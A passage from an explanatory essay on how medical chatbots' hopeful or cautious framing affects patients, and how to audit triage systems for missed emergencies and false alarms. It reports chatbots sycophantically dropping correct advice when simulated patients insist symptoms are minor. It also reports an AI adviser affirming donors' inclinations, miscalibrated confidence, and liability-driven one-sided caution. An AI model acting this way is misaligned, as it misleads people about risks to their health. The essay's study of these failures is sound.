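These intention-to-treat figures compare everyone who was offered the chatbot with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they used it. They measure the effect of sending out the link, which is what a hospital manager would want to know. A developer would rather know how the chatbot affects the people who use it. Comparing users with non-users wouldn't show that, because the users were younger and more often male, employed and new to the hospital, and such patients might get fewer prescriptions anyway.

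The random offer gets around this problem. For every 1,000 visits with an offer, about 46 fewer ended with a prescription than without one, and patients used the chatbot before 171 of the 1,000 visits. If the offer made no difference to people who ignored it, the whole reduction must come from those 171 visits, so the effect on users is 46/171, or about 27 percentage points. The same calculation gives an effect of about 16 points on testing. These are large effects for a single conversation, but the division magnifies the random error along with the effect, and the results apply only to the kind of patient who opens such a link.

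A chatbot can't write a prescription, so it could influence care only through the doctors. Most of the change came from doctors who told the researchers that they welcomed what patients learn elsewhere, while doctors who stressed their own authority changed little. Prescribing of traditional medicine also fell more among doctors who had prescribed a lot of it before. The doctors didn't change how they treated patients without access to the chatbot. Three to six months later, patients who had received the link were no less likely than others to get a prescription. They were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to have a test, but that difference could be due to chance.

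In a survey after the visit, patients with access were also less likely to say they intended to follow the doctor's advice fully (84.5%, compared with 90% of the others). But only 13% of patients answered the survey, and hospital records showed no clear difference in whether people bought their medicines or completed their tests. Doctors who saw patients with access also reported lower compliance, but said these patients described their symptoms more clearly.

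### Why the chatbot warned about medicines but not tests

Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern largely to legal liability. Someone may sue the developer if a chatbot recommends a drug and the patient has a bad reaction, but nobody sues if it recommends a needless blood test, even though the patient and the health system pay for the test. They point out that OpenAI's published guidelines at the time listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as an aim of model behaviour.

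A developer with this incentive leaves most of the cost of a needless test out of C(false alarm), which pushes the threshold towards zero. The developer's system would then send in someone with a one-in-ten-thousand risk as readily as the man with chest pain.

Liability isn't the only possible explanation. Testing before prescribing is often good medicine, and a doctor who couldn't examine the patient would also hesitate to recommend antibiotics. Chen and colleagues accept that the same caution protects users. Their best evidence that design choices matter comes from giving the patients' opening messages to six widely used models. When the models mentioned tests, they recommended them without reservation 92% to 99% of the time, but for medicines the range was 10% to 56%. If the models were only reporting the medical evidence, they should have agreed more closely about medicines. This is a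 fair argument that developers' choices determine how strong the caution is, but it doesn't show whether developers were thinking about lawsuits or patients.

The experiment also tested only one chatbot, which warned about medicines, against no chatbot at all. A neutral chatbot might have caused some of the same fall in prescribing, because better-informed patients ask for fewer drugs. The rise in testing is harder to explain that way. Doctors may have ordered some tests to protect themselves against patients who seemed ready to argue, but the increase was mainly among receptive doctors, and we'd expect defensive testing among those who guard their authority.

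It is unknown whether patients were better off, and Chen and colleagues do not guess. Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe antibiotics, so fewer prescriptions may be an improvement, but the prescribing rate alone can't show whether patients needed the antibiotics that doctors withheld. The extra tests may have caught disease early or wasted money. Patients with access were slightly less likely to return within two weeks, but this is weak evidence that they were healthier, since patients may also stay away because they have lost faith in the hospital.

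### Instructions, descriptions and options to avoid

In Sichuan, the decision-maker received the advice second-hand. Other researchers have shown AI advice directly to the person deciding and varied whether it included instructions on what to do.

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line. Each summary described a man in a mental health emergency. The reader had to choose between sending medical help and calling the police, and was to choose the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers had deliberately trained a language model to suggest the police more often when the man was African-American or Muslim. Some readers received the model's output as an instruction to call for police or medical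 help. Others received only a description, which was either a flag for risk of violence or no flag.

Readers without AI advice showed no detectable bias. When the biased model gave instructions, the odds that clinicians called the police were about 1.5 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and about 1.5 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. The instructions swayed the other readers at least as much. When the same model gave flags instead, neither group treated the men differently by race or religion.

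Flags that only described a risk also made good advice less effective, which weakens the apparent case for leaving the decision to the user. When the model was unbiased, an instruction to call the police nearly tripled the odds that non-experts would do so, while a flag had no clear effect on them. The flags protected these readers from bad advice mainly because they had little influence at all. If the man with chest pain responds the same way, a system that only states his risk may not get him out of the house.

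A later experiment with specialists gave a different result. Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, must decide how much fluid to give and whether to add drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care doctors written cases based on real patients, each with 14 to 16 possible treatments. Five experts had already rated every treatment. The researchers chose difficult cases, on which their AI system performed worse than its average, and presented its advice in one of three formats.

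| Advice shown to the doctors | How often they chose an optimal treatment | How often they would have if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the formats made doctors significantly better or worse than they were without help. But doctors who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, although the recommendations were often poor. When a recommendation was poor, many doctors picked a treatment next to it on the grid of choices, for example by keeping the suggested fluid and changing the drugs. These adjusted plans were optimal far more often than plans that did not resemble the recommendation. Some doctors wrote that disagreeing with the system made them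 think harder about the patient.

Doctors who were told which options to avoid had more trouble with poor advice. When the warnings were against good treatments, they mostly followed them. Doctors chose those treatments 15.5% of the time without AI advice and 4.1% of the time with the warnings. A wrong warning can therefore do harm, and it's harder to correct than a wrong recommendation because it gives doctors no plan to adjust. Many of the doctors in this group said they would rather have been told what to do.

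The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. A list of options to avoid is still an instruction, so Sivaraman and colleagues didn't test the kind of neutral description that worked for Adam and colleagues. Readers of the crisis calls also had only two choices, so they couldn't partly follow an instruction. The man deciding whether to go to hospital is more like those readers, and he lacks the training that let the sepsis doctors improve on bad advice. So he probably won't act without a direct instruction, and would struggle to notice if it were wrong.

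### Warnings about the adviser itself

A chatbot can express doubt about the user's condition ("this might be serious") or about its own reliability ("I might be wrong"). Designers tend to count both as caution, but they can have opposite effects. Suppose the man would rather stay in bed. If the chatbot tells him to go to hospital and then adds that AI makes mistakes, it gives him a reason to ignore the advice.

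*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings on 500 people. One group saw only a standard disclaimer. The other four groups read cards about either the general risks of language models or their risks to health, with or without an explanation of how the models produce those risks. Everyone then watched the same five chatbot conversations on health topics, such as diabetes and loneliness.

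The cards lowered trust in AI health information by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and the health-specific cards lowered it further. But overall, readers of the cards were no more confident about when to rely on AI. People who knew more about AI gained confidence, while people who were less fond of analytical thinking lost some. The cards did not change people's preference for a chatbot over a search engine for emotional companionship.

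Lower trust was probably an improvement for some participants, because in the group with the standard disclaimer, trust was highest among the people who understood language models least. But Zhou and colleagues measured how confident people felt about relying on AI, not whether they relied on it at the right times. A general warning about AI lowers trust in good and bad advice alike, unless the user has another way to tell them apart.

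People may not notice mild hedging in advice. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of how people judge medical advice from chatbots, participants rated the chatbot as confident whether its wording was firm or tentative. One of the tentative replies began "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration", which is hopeful despite the hedge, so it's easy to see why participants heard little doubt in it. In some serious cases, such as a child with a high fever, they were less willing to follow the advice than its apparent confidence would suggest. They seem to have reacted more to the danger in the situation than to the chatbot's wording.

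Some other ways of expressing uncertainty have done better. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) summarises several experiments in which researchers highlighted the uncertain parts of an answer or expressed the uncertainty in its wording. Some of these methods helped people rely on the model when it was right and not when it was wrong, while others didn't. A warning that identifies the doubtful part of an answer seems likely to help more than one that covers the whole answer, because it tells the user what to check.

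### Tone and reasons

The closest thing to a direct test of hopeful against sober AI is a study of charitable donations. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people each talked with one of eight chatbots about a donation. Half the chatbots were optimistic and half pessimistic, and they also differed in how authoritative and how emotional they were. The researchers predicted that the optimistic ones would do better. People who talked with a pessimistic chatbot felt worse and rated it as less trustworthy and less competent, but they tended to donate more.

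The chatbots' overall personalities had no clear effect on donations, so the increase in donations may not be a reliable result. The drop in ratings fits the parents' preference for the optimistic doctor in Mainz. The effect on donations may not carry over to medicine, because hearing about other people's suffering is a reason to give, but a man who gets bad news about his own heart might either go to hospital or close the app.

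In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) separated the manner of advice from the reasons it gives. They asked 240 American investors to rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI system, and rank them again. The system argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, and it used the same evidence with everyone. For some people it matched its tone, punctuation and hedging to their personality, and for some it tied its arguments to their job, age, income or household.

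Tailoring the arguments had a larger effect on people's rankings than tailoring the style. Of the people who heard arguments about their own circumstances, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others, and their rankings also ended up closer to the system's. When the style matched their personality, 53.3% changed their ranking, compared with 40.8% when it didn't. After correction for the number of outcomes tested, this smaller gap could be due to chance. A larger study might still confirm a small effect of style, but matching someone's personality is different from using a hopeful tone.

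For designers, the finding suggests that reasons drawn from the user's situation may persuade users more than a warm or grave tone. If the man has mentioned that he lives alone, the system can point out that nobody will be there to call an ambulance if he collapses, which is true and relevant to his decision. But tailoring made even the experiment's arbitrary rankings more persuasive, so it would presumably do the same for bad medical advice. People who heard tailored arguments felt more influenced but didn't rate the system as more correct or trustworthy, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have missed the change in their decisions.

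Presentation can still strongly affect some choices. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), a chatbot presented one way of dividing a budget as the existing arrangement, and the share of people who chose it rose from 14% to 51%. The same technique made almost no difference when people chose between a moderate-risk and a high-risk option. The effect of framing also depended heavily on the decision when the messengers were human.

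### Advice that people like but don't act on

People can admire an AI adviser without its advice changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for a real £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

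Participants rated the AI about 0.9 standard deviations higher than the human advisers for trustworthiness, for how convincing its advice was, and for the quality of that advice. The AI was also more sycophantic, affirming what the person was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The evidence that advice had no effect was only weak to moderate, so the AI might have lowered donations by a few pounds.

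The donations were similar partly because the advice was similar. When advisers named a sum, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. When the model was asked the same question directly, with no one to advise, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, its advice moved towards what the user already had in mind, so audits of a model's answers to single questions can misjudge the advice people get from it.

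This result doesn't show that AI advice has no effect on behaviour, and it applies especially poorly to medical decisions. How much to give away depends on the donor's own values, which he knows best, and no answer is wrong. The man with chest pain wants to know something he can't work out for himself. He also may not have a settled plan, whereas the donors' first thoughts predicted their final decisions very closely. An adviser that mostly agrees with people will leave donations unchanged, but if the man is inclined to wait, the same agreement could keep him at home with a heart attack.

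The Sichuan experiment is better evidence about medicine, and its result was the reverse of the one with the donors. Patients with access to the chatbot were somewhat less satisfied with their visits, and their care changed. But this evidence also has a gap, because the patients had already decided to see a doctor. The experiment can't show whether a cautious chatbot gets a reluctant person to go to the hospital.

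### The missing trial

Searches of PubMed, an index of medical research, and of a large preprint archive found no trial that randomly gave people hopeful or sober AI advice about their own health and then recorded what happened to them. One may exist elsewhere or be under way. Until one is found, designers have to rely on indirect evidence from studies involving doctors' videos, written cases, stocks and donations.

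Such a trial would need to change only the framing. The chatbot would tell every user with chest pain above the threshold to go to hospital now, half in hopeful words and half in sober ones. Since it would tell none of them to stay at home, the trial would be much easier to justify ethically than one that varied the threshold.

Existing experiments already provide most of the method for a medical trial. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), a study of pension choices in Korea, separately varies whether the recommendation is aggressive or conservative and whether it comes with an explanation, to distinguish the effect of the advice from the effect of its presentation. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compares an ordinary chatbot with an otherwise identical one instructed to help people feel confident in the choice they already favour. Each participant completes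 some tasks with each version and some with no chatbot. A medical trial would have to give each person only one version, because a patient can't go through the same emergency twice, but it could vary the chatbot's instructions in the same way.

The trial would have to be large, because most people with chest pain are not in danger and what matters most is what happens to those who are. Suppose 80% of users with acute coronary syndrome go to hospital promptly after one wording and 70% after the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 290 people with the syndrome in each group. If 4% of users with chest pain have it, they would have to enrol about 14,500 users. That is somewhat more than the number of visits in the Sichuan experiment, but researchers could enrol that many quickly through a chatbot with millions of users. Following up users who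 stay at home and never write again would be much harder, and if they are missing from the data, the wording that persuaded fewer people to go to hospital could look safer.

Nobody in these experiments consulted the same AI adviser for months and received repeated false alarms, so we can only guess from tornado warnings and laboratory alarms whether users would stop listening. The Sichuan hospital also never offered a version of its chatbot that scrutinized tests as closely as medicines. A hospital could compare the two versions using the same booking system, which would tell us more about how the chatbot's one-sided caution affects patients than any argument about liability.

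## Measuring which way a system errs

A designer can find out which way a system errs before any patient relies on it by testing it on cases where doctors have agreed on the right advice. The audit needs cases at every level of urgency and several versions of each case, with the user describing the same problem differently. The auditor counts false reassurance and false alarms separately, compares the probabilities the system gives with what happened to real patients, and rates the wording of the advice separately from the advice itself.

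The best-known audit of this kind is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, by Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They tested ChatGPT Health within days of its launch that January. The tool made serious errors in both directions, but researchers have since disagreed about how much of the result came from the test's design.

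### Cases with agreed answers

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, ranging from a sore throat to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. One version of each scenario included only symptoms and history, and another added measurements such as heart rate and blood test results. The tool had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, or going to the emergency department now.

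Three doctors on the research team separately chose the right level for each case, using published guidelines. Their agreement was 0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For half the cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The researchers then ran all 60 cases under 16 conditions, covering every combination of the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether something made care hard to reach. This produced 960 responses.

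An agreed answer reflects an action threshold. The doctors decided that a patient with new chest pain on exertion should see a doctor within 24–48 hours, so advice to go to the emergency department tonight would count as over-triage. A designer who considers a missed heart attack 50 times as bad as a needless visit might want that advice. Before using someone else's cases, she should check that the doctors who set the answers weighed the two errors roughly as she does.

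Test cases work well in pairs that differ in the detail that should change the advice. ynet's *שואלים את הצ'אט אם להיבדק?*, a news report in Hebrew, describes an Israeli study that did this with about 15 recommendations against needless tests and treatments. In one pair, a young man whose back had hurt since he helped a friend move house didn't need a scan, but a woman with a history of breast cancer and new back pain that got worse at night did. The pair can reveal whether a system is cautious regardless of the details, because such a system would recommend a scan for both patients and be wrong about the man.

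Six models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did well on these cases. They wrongly advised against necessary care 0.6% of the time and recommended needless care 5.4% of the time. Most of the needless care involved just two topics (small thyroid lumps found by chance and routine ECGs for people at low risk), which an auditor couldn't tell from the average alone.

### Counting both errors

ChatGPT Health did much worse. These are its results for the 480 responses to cases with a single right answer.

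| Agreed answer | Responses | Right | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

Overall the tool was right 66% of the time, but that figure doesn't show which way it erred. The average error can also mislead. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* numbers the four levels from 1 to 4 and subtracts the right level from the recommended one. If a system rates one emergency a level too low and one mild case a level too high, its average error is zero, although it got both wrong. The psychiatric study therefore also reports the average size of the errors, ignoring their direction.

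The size of a false alarm also matters. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that the tool told no one without an emergency to go to the emergency room, and that in mild cases it advised steps like booking an appointment. That can be true only of the milder cases. The only level above "within 24–48 hours" is the emergency department, so the tool must have sent people there in 35 of the 160 responses to cases at that level.

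Suppose OpenAI had responded by making every recommendation one level more urgent. The tool would have caught all 33 emergencies it missed, because it had rated each of them "within 24–48 hours". But it would also have sent 158 of the 160 people who needed care within 24–48 hours to the emergency department, instead of 35, and told everyone who could have stayed at home to see a doctor. Correct answers would have fallen from 318 to at most 74. A general shift towards caution can't help the tool distinguish a dangerous asthma attack from the less urgent cases it puts in the same category.

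(Some of the pattern comes from the scale itself. Nobody can under-triage a patient who should stay at home, or over-triage one who should be in the emergency department, so even random mistakes would produce false alarms at one end and misses at the other.)

Adding measurements reduced over-triage of people who could stay at home from 95.3% to 34.4%, which suggests that much of the tool's caution came from a lack of information. Measurements made no clear difference in the emergencies. The tool's explanations repeatedly cited reassuring signs, such as an asthma patient still being able to speak in full sentences. Requiring urgent advice whenever the tool identifies certain danger signs would probably help more than making it more cautious about everything.

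### How many cases an audit needs

If a system misses 10 of 200 separate emergencies, its observed miss rate is 5%, but another 200 emergencies would probably give a different figure. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from 2.7% to 9.0%, so the system may be missing anywhere from one emergency in 37 to one in 11.

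Even a system that misses none of 300 emergencies could have a true miss rate of about 1%, by the rule of three applied earlier to coma patients. At that rate, it would miss about 40 of 4,000 users with acute coronary syndrome.

TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes a trial in which doctors watched patients talk to Google's medical chatbot, AMIE, and could step in if a patient was at risk. They never needed to in the 98 conversations analysed, though the true rate of needed interventions could still be about 3%. That rate also covers all conversations, and most primary care patients aren't having an emergency, so it doesn't show how often AMIE would miss one. If five of the 98 patients had been having an emergency, catching all five would rule out only miss rates above 45%.

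All this arithmetic assumes separate cases. ChatGPT Health's 64 emergency responses came from four cases, each run 16 times with small changes. One referee objected, in the review file that Ramaswamy and colleagues published with the paper, that the researchers hadn't really tested the tool 960 times if the changes barely affected its answers. Statisticians adjust for this with

effective number of cases = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

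where *n* is the number of responses, *m* is the number of responses per case, and *ρ* is the correlation between responses to the same case. The tool missed the four cases 13, 15, 5 and 0 times out of 16, which gives a *ρ* of about 0.62. The 64 responses are then worth about six separate cases. Three misses in six would give an interval from 19% to 81%. (Four cases are too few to estimate *ρ* well, so even this is rough.)

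The four cases also involved only two illnesses. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses and ketoacidosis for the other five. After the referees complained, the researchers tried four textbook emergencies (stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta), and the tool got all 128 responses right. Pooling the two sets would lower the miss rate from 52% to 17% just by changing the mix of illnesses. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a blog post for American family doctors, says that the tool under-triaged 52% of true emergencies. It would be more accurate to say that it usually under-triaged one kind of asthma attack. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, similarly says in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the tool handled textbook emergencies well but often misjudged how long other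 patients could wait.

Comparing two versions of a system takes even more cases. An auditor needs about 430 separate emergencies for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 10% to 5%. Running both versions on the same emergencies usually reduces this number, because the auditor can compare the answers case by case.

### OpenAI's reply, and a replication

OpenAI objected to the format. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the company had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that it was still improving the tool before a wider release. Another spokesperson called the study "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios", according to Healthcare Brew. The test did require the tool to use only the information in one message and choose a single letter from A to D, even if it would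 normally have asked a question first.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argued to the referees that their cases were tidier than anything a frightened person would type, so real performance was unlikely to be better. It could still be better, because a chatbot that can ask questions might recover what the user left out, but OpenAI's reply gives no evidence that this happens. Sumant Ranji, a hospital doctor who studies diagnosis, writes in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the real test will be triage in practice, where he thinks human clinicians still do better.

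Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested the objection on six other models because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region. They used the same 60 cases and varied the wording and the answer format. The last column covers the same four emergency cases.

| Wording and answer | Right, all cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
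|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, one letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The change in format tripled the measured rate of missed emergencies but hardly affected overall accuracy. The result also counts against OpenAI's argument, because the models scored worst when they answered ordinary messages in ordinary prose.

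Those answers were better than the scores suggest. Two of the six models also converted every answer to a letter, including their own, and every miss was an answer they converted to "within 24–48 hours". The advice for the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis was to check her blood sugar and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she couldn't take them, but the scale has no level for "today". In 60% of the free-text answers, the urgency depended on something the user still had to check or report, and a single-message test ends before the user can do so.

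Fraile Navarro and colleagues also question the agreed answer for the asthma case. A doctor who reviewed it for them didn't think the emergency department was the only defensible choice for someone who could speak in full sentences. The objection is more convincing for the version without measurements. The other version included low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide. Ramaswamy and colleagues, citing asthma guidelines, read these as a sign that the patient's breathing was about to fail. ChatGPT Health still advised waiting in 13 of 16 responses to that version.

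In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, the answer format had the opposite effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. So an auditor can't correct for format by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The models also wrote a new answer for each format, so the comparison can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

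Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend letting the model ask questions and giving it answers written in advance, so that the patient is the same for every model. Auditors could reasonably add a finer time scale. If they record when the user would reach a doctor, they don't have to decide whether "today" counts as a miss.

### Changing how the user tells it

In the ChatGPT Health test, a remark that friends or family had played down the symptoms made no clear difference in cases with one right answer. In borderline cases, 13.3% of recommendations differed from the tool's usual one with the remark, compared with 3.3% without it. Only 21 of the 40 changes in borderline cases were towards less urgent care.

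Those remarks came in the first message, and no one argued with the tool afterwards. Mediafax's *AI îi face pe plac pacientului*, a Romanian news report, describes a British study of what chatbots do when a simulated patient argues. The researchers, who presented the study at a medical congress in 2026, wrote seven cases of suspected sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, and tried them on five free chatbots. The chatbots maintained their advice to see a specialist in all 350 conversations where the patient accepted it, but in only 225 of 350 (64%) where the patient insisted that the problem wasn't serious.

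The chatbots gave way even when the danger was plain. When a patient who had already fallen asleep at the wheel played it down, they kept to the right advice in 32% of conversations. The medical facts were the same in both versions, so the change in advice was sycophancy. A test with one message per case would have missed it. An auditor checking a system for the man with chest pain should include a version in which he replies that it's only indigestion.

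The wording of a probability can also change a model's advice. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights, and stated the same odds either as a gain ("80% chance of success") or as a loss ("20% chance of not succeeding"). Seven models had to answer yes, no or uncertain. The answer changed in 32.4% of the comparisons. The rate ranged from 21.6% for one of Alibaba's Qwen models to 63.3% for OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini.

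Reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.63%. The most common change was from uncertain on the gain version to no on the loss version. In a follow-up, the researchers restated the odds in a standard form before the model answered. This cut the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%, so the wording of the odds seems to have caused most of them.

Whether the loss wording makes a model safer depends on the decision. It pushed models away from acting, which is cautious if the action is a risky investment but could mean giving up too early if the action is a treatment that might save someone's life. The wording changed the models' risk ratings most when the chance of success was 20%, the lowest Zhang and colleagues tried, and the effect may not be the same size at 4%.

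### Checking the probabilities

ChatGPT Health also had to state how confident it was in each recommendation. Its confidence averaged 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong. After the researchers adjusted for how hard each case was, higher confidence didn't predict a right answer. The chatbots in the psychiatric triage study rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of responses, including all 23 in which they under-rated an emergency. A designer therefore can't use stated confidence to decide which answers a nurse should check.

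A system's confidence in its recommendation is different from its estimate of the danger, and testing that estimate requires records of real people, because a written case has no outcome. Suppose a chatbot had given the 280 callers in Alkmaar an average risk of 2%, which amounts to five or six cases of acute coronary syndrome. There were 13. If the true risk had been 2%, chance would produce 13 or more cases only about once in 200 times, so the auditor could be fairly sure that the chatbot had an optimistic bias. She should repeat the comparison separately for low, medium and high estimates, because a chatbot that overestimates the risk for young callers and underestimates it for old ones can still be accurate on average.

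The same method works for a prognosis. The auditor gives the model the records of patients who have since died, as they stood at the time of the forecast, and asks how long half of similar patients would live. If the estimates are well calibrated, about half the patients will have outlived them. She should ask once as a colleague and once as the patient, because doctors tend to give patients a more optimistic estimate than they privately believe, and a model trained on human writing could have learned to do the same.

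### Rating the wording

An accurate recommendation can still be misleadingly worded, and people rating the wording shouldn't be influenced by whether they agree with the advice. Zhang and colleagues had three people rate 140 pairs of answers for how risky the action sounded, how directive the answer was and how certain it seemed. The raters didn't know which model had written an answer or how the question had put the odds. On a scale from 1 to 5, answers to the loss version sounded riskier (3.51, against 3.24) and more directive (3.55, against 3.23). Agreement between the raters was only moderate, at 0.57 for risk and 0.42 for certainty on a scale where 1 is perfect, so one person's impression of a system's tone isn't very reliable.

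A system's tendency to give false hope deserves a separate test. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow their developers' behaviour specifications, including OpenAI's rule that models should be rationally optimistic. One model wrote messages designed to test the rule, another answered them, and a third judged the answers. In the published example, a student who has failed an exam wants encouragement. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 failed the test because it made unrealistic guarantees, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed with more balanced encouragement.

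That is one example, about an exam, from models that their developers have since replaced. A count of failures also wouldn't show how often a model gives false hope in ordinary use, because the researchers chose messages that would draw out both good and bad answers. Designers can still use SpecEval's method, with messages about patients instead of students. A message from someone who asks to hear that her father will wake up would be a harder test than the exam.

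People need to check the verdicts of model judges. Another OpenAI rule required models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. The judges failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR. Training a model to score well with those judges would have made it less useful to someone trying to help a person who had just collapsed.

Medical disclaimers are easy to count, and they have become rare. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sonali Sharma and colleagues searched models' answers to 500 medical questions for statements that the model is no substitute for professional advice. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models. A model can drop all its disclaimers and still send the man with chest pain to hospital, so this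 decline doesn't show a shift from caution to hope. An auditor should count disclaimers about the model separately from warnings about the user's condition.

Anything else the product displays needs the same tests as the advice. ChatGPT Health sometimes shows a banner with a crisis line number. Ramaswamy and colleagues tried seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each with and without measurements, and the banner appeared in only four of the 14 versions. The danger is usually greater when a patient has thought of a method, but the banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to such patients and in 23 of 96 responses to patients who had active suicidal thoughts without a method.

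Each of those totals comes from only one of the three scenarios, so they are weak evidence that the banner appears more often for lower-risk patients. There is much stronger evidence that the banner is unreliable. In one scenario it appeared in all 16 responses, but it appeared in none after the researchers added normal laboratory results, which don't indicate whether someone is suicidal.

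## Changing a system's behaviour through thresholds, written rules and training

Suppose an audit finds that a symptom-advice chatbot misses one emergency in ten. To reduce this rate, its designer can add a rule outside the model, give the model written instructions, or ask the model's developer to change its behaviour specification or training. An outside rule can change one threshold without changing anything else. Training is much less precise, and a model trained only to sound kinder may also get more facts wrong.

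### Rules outside the model

The designer can split the work between the model and a few lines of ordinary code. The model estimates the risk for the man with chest pain, the code compares that estimate with the threshold, and the model writes its answer around the recommendation the code returns. With a threshold of 2%, an estimate of 4% always produces "go to hospital". If the designer later raises the threshold to 3%, the advice changes only for people whose estimates lie between 2% and 3%.

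This arrangement depends heavily on the estimate. If the man insists that it's only indigestion, a sycophantic model may lower its estimate from 4% to 1%, and the code will then apply the correct threshold to an estimate that is too low. One remedy is to have the model extract only the facts, such as his age and how long the pain has lasted, and have a separate formula calculate the risk from those, so that his opinion about the cause doesn't affect the estimate.

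Code can also correct a bias that an audit has measured. Imagine again that a chatbot gave the callers in Alkmaar an average risk of 2%, when 4.6% of them had acute coronary syndrome. Multiplying the odds by about 2.4 would bring its average roughly into line with what happened, and a caller it had put at 1% would move to just over 2%, enough to send him in. Unlike inflating an estimate to get people to comply, this brings the number closer to the truth. (With only 13 cases to go on, the right multiplier could be a good deal higher or lower.)

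A rule that acts on danger signs instead of probabilities could have caught ChatGPT Health's mistake in the asthma case. But such a rule can misfire if it only looks for words, because a user who writes "no trouble breathing" has still written "trouble breathing". The designer also has to check the finished answer, because a model that must recommend the hospital can still add that the heavy dinner is probably the cause, and the man may act on that instead.

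An outside rule can also decide which model answers. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a router, a program that in 2025 sent the parts of ChatGPT conversations showing acute distress to slower models that reason before they answer. In October 2025 OpenAI trained a faster model, GPT-5 Instant, to handle these parts, reported that it did so equally well, and began sending some of them to that model instead. A router does not change the models, so its main side effects are delay and harm from conversations it sends to the wrong model.

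### Instructions from the deploying company

A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually can't retrain it, so it relies on written instructions, which easily change how the model frames its advice. In January 2026 OpenAI made one ChatGPT model's default manner more conversational by rewriting the instructions the model receives before each conversation.

Instructions are a cruder way to change the threshold. "Be cautious" moves it by an amount nobody has chosen, and the shift can be very large. In *SoundnessBench*, the harsher instruction led a model to reject nearly every proposal, good or weak. If a company gave a medical chatbot a similar instruction, missed emergencies might disappear, and the company might conclude that the instruction had worked unless it also counted the false alarms.

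Naming the error and the action helps, as in "If the user may have a condition that can kill within a day, tell them to go to hospital now, before you say anything else." The company could add a figure of 2%, but Cho and Koshiyama found a gap between models' probabilities and their recommendations, so the model may not use the figure as a cutoff. If the number matters, the company should apply it in code.

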